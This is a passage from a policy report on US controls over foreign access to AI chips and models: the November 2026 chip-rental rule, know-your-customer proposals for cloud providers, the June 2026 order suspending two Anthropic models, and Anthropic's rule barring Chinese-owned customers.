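BIS's reading also better explains Nvidia's reported demand that its data-centre customers get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. An operator that met this condition would usually have no Chinese customer using more than half of its computing power, but the condition would not keep a large data centre below 12 million TPP. The two measures differ, because Nvidia counts business from all Chinese customers together and BIS looks at one company's share of the computing power.

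### How China and the affected countries responded

China's government objected within a day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither specified a countermeasure, but China's control of rare earths makes the threat credible. By Tan's figure, China produces 93 per cent of the world's magnets.

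Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbours. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised to comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that the rule was already in force, but held back a formal notice to the country's 117 approved data-centre projects while the ministry sought clarification from Washington.

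Malaysia is also preparing a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import. The government hopes to introduce the bill in 2027, after the February deadline. The law could eventually provide some of the information that sellers need, if the ministry is willing to share it.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line on 1 December, saying Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar described the US condition as allowing chips that American companies make in Malaysia to be exported only to the United States. The November rule contains no such restriction, so he may have misunderstood it or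 been referring to other trade negotiations. Either way, Malaysia has not agreed to keep Chinese customers out of its data centres.

Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' export controls, offered to help US officials carry out checks. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government tracks the advanced chips in Singapore's own data centres and knows how they are used. He expected to manage any loss of trade in chips bound for other countries and was more concerned about whether local companies could get chips. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted users.

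### What the industry did

Chip sellers reacted faster than governments. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let the companies ship their orders, according to three people cited in the Financial Times report that CNA republished. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The reported halt did not include Brazil, the fifth country on BIS's list.

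The halt went further than the rule, which let shipments already on their way arrive by 21 December and exempted American buyers from the new destination licence. But a seller that could not yet tell which data centres had adequate records ran a legal risk with almost every order. For now, such caution probably restricts Chinese companies more than any licence decision by BIS, and it also hurts operators that have no Chinese customers.

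Almost at once, some bankers for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to provide computing power to ByteDance, stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That figure is one of the better indications of how large the rental trade had become, though some of the business may resume once companies obtain licences.

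SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run their finished models abroad. The rule has no exemption for running models, so a developer using more than 757 H100s at one foreign data centre would still need its supplier or landlord to get a licence. But the developer could split that work among many small providers more easily than it could split a training run.

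## Identity checks for customers who rent chips inside the United States

A foreign company can rent 5,000 H100s in a Virginia data centre without anyone applying for an export licence, because Nvidia sold the chips to a buyer in the United States and they have stayed there. The customer sends code and data over a network and gets results back. BIS has long regarded this as a service outside its rules, and the control it introduced in November 2026 applies only to data centres abroad.

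Being on the Entity List makes little difference for a customer renting chips, because the list restricts supplies of goods, software and technology, and rented computing time is none of these. However, Avellar and Grunewald note that one narrow rule may require Americans to get a licence for providing AI training services if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a restricted country. A provider that knows little about its customer will rarely know this.

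The gap matters because so much computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the US share of the performance in its dataset at about 75 per cent, with China second at 15 per cent. Tan found much less information about Chinese companies renting chips in the United States than in Southeast Asia, but US providers have no duty to find out who their customers are. The proposals for closing the gap would require them to do so.

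### The 2021 order and the proposed rule

President Trump signed the first order on the subject on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records of them. It was aimed at hackers who rent American servers to disguise where their attacks come from. Commerce proposed a rule three years later.

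President Biden's executive order of October 2023 said that cloud providers should report foreign customers who used their services to train a frontier model. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed combining this duty with identity checks. American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services would have had to identify every foreign customer and its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. They would have had to record at least the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it connected from.

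This identity check had no minimum rental size, so it would have applied even to a student in Lyon renting one small server. Providers would also have had to question American customers, at least to confirm that they were American.

The reporting duty was much narrower. Under the initial criteria in Biden's order, it applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A customer who rented 50,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed would have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days, but the provider would not have had to report the training run because the cluster was too small.

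Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the government would also have had limited powers to act on a report. It could make a provider restrict access for an account, or for a whole country, over malicious cyber activity, but it had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for reporting training runs. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still require identity checks, but it appears never to have issued a final rule. Ansari overstates the case in arguing that Biden's order showed that reporting by cloud providers was feasible in practice, because the proposed duties on those providers never took effect.

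The Remote Access Security Act, now pending in the Senate, would let BIS regulate chip rentals inside the United States. For now, a Chinese company faces stricter US rules when it rents chips in Malaysia than when it rents them in Virginia.

### California's duty on cluster operators

California's legislature passed a similar duty in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models by State Senator Scott Wiener. It did not distinguish between foreign and American customers. An operator would have had to act whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered" model, which generally meant one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would then have had to:

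- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing power for;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment each time if it kept renting on that scale;
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty went beyond anything in the federal proposal, which was mainly about information. But SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to define a computing cluster, so it also would not have covered a provider with 50,000 H100s.

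Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the cluster duty, which used the same measure of size. California passed a narrower law on frontier developers the following year, without the cluster duty.

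### Checking only the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a more selective scheme, modelled on the checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. It would cover only the few customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, and reviewing it regularly as training became more efficient.

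A customer above the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also have to identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 per cent of it, and give their nationality, home address and a government identity number. The provider would check this against official registers and ask what the computing power was for.

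The provider would report a customer to the government if it matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include being on the Entity List, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing power than leading models normally need. This could catch some companies that BIS's headquarters test misses, such as those with several Chinese minority owners but no Chinese parent.

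Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to forbid large rentals to companies on the Entity List without a licence. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would drive business away from American providers and encourage China to build its own capacity. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment on US policy, they also argued that renting has an advantage over selling because a provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage.

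A provider cannot be sure beforehand how much computing power a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The provider would end access at 100 per cent if it had not completed its checks by then. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or far more. Orders large enough to reach the threshold run to tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the provider would often know about them in advance.

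### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues extend the idea beyond identity checks. They describe four roles a compute provider could play for regulators and assess how far existing technology allows each one.

| Role | What the provider would do | What is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models, data and algorithms from theft | Stops most opportunistic thieves, but not state-backed hackers |
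| Record-keeper | Keep data on who uses how much computing power | Providers already collect most of it for billing |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether their use matches what they declared | Can estimate the type and size of a large job, but cannot see which data or model it involves |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end access for customers who break the rules | Can close an account, but cannot reliably block one particular model |

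Verification requires the provider to check what customers are doing, whereas record-keeping is largely passive. Suppose a customer says it is training several small models, but 30,000 chips are working together on one job. A provider that only keeps records would store the usage data in case a regulator asked for it later, while one that verifies would notice the discrepancy, ask for an explanation and perhaps alert the government.

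For enforcement, the same paper suggests, among other measures, that a provider could refuse to start a very large job until the customer proved that it had notified the government. The provider would only need to check a receipt, not judge whether the model was dangerous.

The main weakness of relying on cloud companies for these checks is that they are not independent of AI developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank has little reason to help a money launderer, but a cloud company may profit directly when its own model or its partner's succeeds. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme and, for companies that both rent out chips and develop AI, possibly direct inspection by the regulator.

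### How to count a customer's computing power

A provider can estimate a customer's total from its invoices, using a method that Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. An H100 does about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations a second, and a year has 31,536,000 seconds. If a customer rents 757 H100s for a year and uses them at 40 per cent, the total is

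757 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

That is just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. (A foreign data centre can rent the same number of H100s to Chinese companies before the November rule applies.)

The result is an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have spent part of the year on experiments or on running finished models. Egan and Heim say that total usage could be two to four times what the final training run needs. The result also depends on the assumed utilisation, and at 30 per cent the same chips would do 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

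A provider can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the machines' activity. Chips have counters that record the instructions they carry out, and power draw and memory traffic give rougher indications. But these readings reveal more about the customer's work, so the contract would have to state clearly what the provider collects and why.

The formula can also be used to check claims. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By the calculation above, those chips would do about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough. An error of that size could affect whether a provider decides to check a customer.

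### Splitting the work among providers

A customer that rents 757 H100s from each of three companies for a year gets about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total, but each company sees only 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Banks call this kind of splitting *structuring*. After US law required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began dividing large sums into smaller ones.

Egan and Heim's warnings would help a little here. With a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, each provider would get the 50 per cent warning after about 193 days and the 80 per cent warning after about 309. But if the customer rented 390 chips from each of six providers, it would stay below 50 per cent at all of them and still get 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

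Slow links between sites make it harder to split a training run among several providers at once, but a developer can use them one after another, saving the unfinished model at one and continuing at the next. For this reason Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing it has used. A developer trying to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation needs about 32,500 H100s. If it changes provider every month, each provider sees only a third of the total computation, but all three see the 32,500 chips.

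Customers could also try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers at the same time. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-placed threshold makes this impractical. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the computing power of the last, so if the threshold is slightly above what today's models need, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers.

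This argument is convincing for a company trying to lead the field, since few providers can supply a tenth of a frontier cluster. It is much less convincing for a company that wants to train a model at twice the threshold, because that company needs only three providers. Smaller orders are also easy to place. Copenhagen Economics (2025) reports evidence of more than 100 providers of computing power for generative AI and says that buyers often use several, so using three is no reason for suspicion.

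The remaining option is for providers to share information. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power each provider has supplied to each large customer, with a shared system like those that banks use to detect fraud. They rate the audits as moderately effective and consider the sharing probably necessary. Heim and Egan had also recommended checking customers below the threshold for signs that they had split up their work.

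Cloud companies are competitors, however, and exchanging customer lists could break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed, as it did in 2014 for sharing information about cyber threats. They also mention *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Sharing still depends on good identity checks. If a developer rents from three providers through a different shell company each time, the lists will have no name in common unless the providers have already traced all three companies to the same owner.

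### Cost, privacy and moving abroad

Banking suggests that identity checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting law in its first decade or so, and banks' compliance rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

A high threshold avoids most of the cost, because it limits detailed checks to the few companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on computing. The rule proposed in 2024 set no such threshold for its identity checks. A committee that advises the president on telecommunications security had already criticised universal checks on foreign customers as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues did not defend that part of the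 proposal.

Privacy is harder to settle. A provider can count chip-hours without reading any code or data, so measuring usage reveals little beyond what is already on the bill. Identity checks are more intrusive because they collect home addresses and identity numbers, and foreign customers have reason to wonder who will see them. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. As a possible compromise, providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would pass on to the United States the information the two governments had agreed to share.

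Customers who dislike the checks could rent chips in another country. When Egan and Heim wrote, this was probably the best argument against the United States acting alone, and they recommended an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues added that the United States could limit access to advanced chips to countries that join the scheme. The November rule has since given Chinese customers a reason to rent inside the United States instead, but customers from other countries could still leave.

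### Running a model instead of training one

The schemes above are mostly designed to detect training, which keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks. Running a finished model produces many small requests, which are much easier to spread among providers. If the customer uses a model through its developer's API, the cloud provider sees only the developer's account, so only the developer can check who is making the requests.

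A threshold for training also misses improvements that come from spending more computing power when a model runs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models through such methods. In principle, a provider could look for unusual surges in use, such as when someone searches a large amount of software for security flaws, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use.

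They also question whether automatically inspecting customers' activity would be legal or commercially viable at the required scale. The doubt is reasonable, though many of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services and would bear some of the cost. They think the methods would work best together. For example, if an automated filter flagged dangerous content just as a customer's usage rose sharply, the provider might have grounds to examine a few specific records, unless it had already verified that the customer had a legitimate reason for the work.

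## The June 2026 US order blocking foreign access to two Anthropic models

A developer that keeps its model on servers can cut off a customer at any moment, and the US government made use of this in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so that night it switched both models off for every customer. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

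### What the Commerce Department ordered

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They share the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending software against attack. The government feared that people could get round the safeguards and use the models to break into computer systems.

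Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. From then on, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export, reexport or transfer either model. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in News Times (2026) that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

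Export lawyers call this an *"is informed" letter*. It lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Before this order, the department had never applied one to all foreigners worldwide.

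### Who counted as foreign

BIS's headquarters test for chips depends on who owns the buyer, whereas the June order was based on users' location and nationality. It relied partly on the US legal concept of a *deemed export*, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Canadian engineer working for an American company in Ohio therefore had to be covered by a licence, as did a firm in Munich.

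Company ownership seems not to have mattered, since published accounts of the letter do not mention it. A Chinese-owned company in California could apparently have let its American staff use Fable 5, while an American-owned company there would have had to deny its Canadian staff access.

The accounts differ on whether the order covered Americans abroad. Axios reported that the controls applied to any location outside the United States, which would include a US citizen travelling in France. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions only foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes those employees as "foreign-born", a much larger group than foreign nationals because it includes naturalised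 Americans. Anthropic's wording is more reliable, since the company had the letter.

Anthropic could not apply either test. A subscriber's card and email address do not reveal citizenship, and many people used the models through another company's product, so Anthropic dealt with that company, not with them. To obey the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed thousands of business customers to check their users' passports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider setting up nationality checks. The identity checks proposed for cloud providers covered only the customer and its owners, not every user.

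### How one letter reached every user

BIS can refuse a data centre more chips, but it cannot switch off the ones already there. Customers never receive a copy of a hosted model, so if the servers stop responding, every product that depends on the model loses access to it, no matter how many companies are between the developer and the user.

The government therefore needed to deal with only one company. It did not have to know who the downstream deployers were or have jurisdiction over them.

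Withdrawing access also has limits. Customers keep whatever the model has already produced for them. A developer outside American jurisdiction could ignore such a letter, and a developer that had already published its model's weights would be unable to comply.

### What happened to the companies downstream

GitHub, Microsoft's software platform, added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 9 June (GitHub, 2026). Paying customers were to get it in ten places, including several code editors, the GitHub website and its phone app. On 12 June GitHub suspended the model in all of them and apologised.

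Vercel's AI Gateway gives software companies access to models from several developers. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it didn't know "if or when" the model would return. These customers weren't directly involved in the dispute, but they had to plan without knowing whether they would regain access.

Fable 5 also disappeared from the cloud marketplaces of Microsoft (Foundry), Amazon and Google. Anthropic restored the model on its own platform first and promised to bring it back to the three marketplaces as quickly as possible. Companies that had bought access through a cloud provider therefore had to wait longer than those that had bought it from Anthropic.

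The damage to most of these customers was probably modest, because they had had Fable 5 for three days at most and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers, claimed much more serious harm and sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion claims in its complaint that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It is hard to see how a company could come to depend so heavily on a model in three days. But Legion had done nothing to cause the order and had no chance to contest it beforehand. Because it has staff in Canada, even a perfectly targeted order would have affected it.

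The order also took a tool away from people defending computer systems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had already found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Mythos 5 was so new that most of these must have been found with the preview version partners received in April. If partners still had the preview, they lost only Mythos 5's improvements over it.

### How access returned

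David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote soon after the shutdown that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that it could lift the control. Lifting the control took 18 days of negotiation and two more letters.

In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the organisations were American and operated and defended critical infrastructure.

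On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which expressly included deemed exports in the withdrawal. Foreign employees in the United States could therefore use the models again without a licence.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
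| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on Lutnick's list |
| 1 July | The general public | The listed organisations, with others to follow |

The model with fewer safeguards became available again first, because the government could identify its users. Fable 5, which was designed to be safe enough for the general public, returned only after officials were satisfied with its safeguards.

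Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to an older model. The company admitted that the filter would also stop more harmless requests during routine coding, so deployers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before release;
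- to tell them quickly about serious ways round the safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

The 30 June letter ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Anthropic said the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, American and foreign, would get access, so informal screening continued.

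### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

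The law firm mainly doubts that using a model through an API is an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that remote access is not an export under current law. BIS later defended its rule on rented chips as a control on hardware, but that argument does not apply here because Anthropic's customers received no hardware.

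It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the regulations, which define the term as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not say what that item was. The AI Diffusion Rule had tried to control trained weights, but Anthropic's customers never get them.

The order's worldwide scope is the hardest part to justify, because a provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is a weak basis for blocking a hospital in Dublin from using the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. The government could add that a spy can open an account from any country, so blocking a few countries would have achieved little. That argument helps explain why the government wanted a worldwide ban, but it does less to show that Congress authorised one.

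Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the company sued. That probably left the court with little to decide.

The order was also in tension with the president's own policy. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). One section set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models and stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing. The executive order creates no new licensing power, but it leaves intact the powers departments already have under other laws. It therefore doesn't bar mandatory licensing, although a White House official later described it as doing so. Lutnick could use export law without breaching it, and a developer that took it as a promise not to require licences was mistaken.

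### Complaints about the process

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair procedure based on technical evidence. It said that it had received only verbal evidence before the shutdown. The company later tested several less capable models, including competitors', and reported that they could do the same things that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but the finding raises a fair question about why the order covered only one developer.

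Four members of the House, two from each party, asked that question on 18 June. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they put twelve questions to Lutnick, including whether models still on sale had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the steps that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

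Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because an "is informed" letter follows a different process from a licence application, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing models, did that kind of work. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied, though it may have reached that view only after 12 June.

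Some observers suspected that the administration was using the order to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. Just Security reported this speculation without endorsing it. The suspicion is less convincing because two weeks after the order, the government asked Anthropic's main competitor to hold back a model too.

### Allies and their dependence on American models

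G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after the shutdown. The dispute had fuelled European distrust of American dominance in AI, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The order made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to American as well as European interests. She pointed out that the two economies use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (The National, 2026). Because of these links, a European bank with weaker defences against hackers is a problem for American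 banks too.

In *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on the first day of the summit, the French AI and Digital Council drew a harsher conclusion, calling the shutdown a step towards making such cut-offs normal and arguing for greater European autonomy in digital technology. The council described the measure as a suspension for non-US users, but Americans lost the models as well. Americans, however, had more ways to challenge it. Legion could sue in Washington and members of Congress could question Lutnick, while a company in Lyon had to hope that its government would raise the matter.

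The shutdown did little direct harm to Europe, since it lasted less than three weeks and affected two new models. The case for autonomy rests on the risk that a future shutdown could affect models that hospitals or banks had used for years. European companies can reduce that risk by staying able to switch between developers, although this would not help if Washington restricted several American developers at once. A model running on their own machines would protect them better, if it was good enough.

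### Government screening since June

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The article, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but could not explain how officials made their choices.

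OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users. After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models with one letter. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company is free to decline such a request, but doing so would be a large commercial risk.

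On 4 August the administration settled on a more general arrangement, a voluntary framework that it presented to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House but has not published. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together the main terms from people familiar with the discussions and from other reports. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said neither condition is clearly defined. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review, during which its own staff may have only limited access to it.

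Under the June executive order, developers and the government choose together which trusted partners get a model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The list of partners is also secret, so a hospital or software company left off it may not know why a competitor has a better model.

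Critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation object to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules for AI, argues that rules to protect the public do not work if only technology companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the administration in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished then (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

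Small developers worry about being left out. The framework apparently does not cover open-weight models. Their makers therefore avoid a review, but cautious customers may prefer closed models that the government has examined. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review.

The framework reportedly covers only the period before a model goes on general sale. After that, the developer's own terms, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, determine who may buy access, and the government does not vet each customer.

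## Anthropic's ownership rule and the resale of model access

Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers on 4 September 2025. Its terms of service already barred people from using its Claude models in certain places, including China, but Chinese companies had kept access through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes any organisation that companies from those places own by more than 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates.

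The idea resembles BIS's headquarters test for chips. But Anthropic wrote this rule itself, and no government agency enforces it.

### Who is excluded

The 50 per cent figure is only an example. The rule bars every organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, and majority-owned companies are one case of that. The difference matters for less simple structures:

- If several Chinese companies hold minority stakes that add up to more than half of a firm, Anthropic's rule excludes it, though BIS's headquarters test might not.
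- If a Shenzhen company owns exactly half of a joint venture in Singapore, the venture is not *more than* half Chinese-owned. Anthropic would have to show that the Shenzhen company controls it in some other way. BIS's suspended affiliates rule starts at exactly half.
- If a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 80 per cent of a software firm, multiplying the stakes gives 0.60 × 0.80 = 48 per cent. The Shenzhen company still controls both firms, so the broader wording should exclude the software firm.

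Anthropic's main argument is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary can't refuse any more easily than its parent. It also fears that these companies would train competing models on Claude's answers. This fear is partly commercial, since Anthropic would lose sales to those models.

OpenAI and Google also restrict their leading models by region. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API cannot be reached directly from countries including China, Russia and Iran, and that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries. A limit based only on the customer's location would let a Shenzhen company buy through an office in Singapore, which Anthropic's rule forbids.

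The developers agree more closely on how customers may use a model's answers. The major ones forbid using those answers to train a competing model. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of breaking their terms in this way.

These are private rules, although people often take them for US law. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), for example, attributes the exclusion of Chinese users from Claude and ChatGPT to the US government. The government restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026, but otherwise the developers have mainly relied on their own terms. A Chinese company that gets around those terms breaks a contract but usually not an export rule.

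### From the developer to the end user

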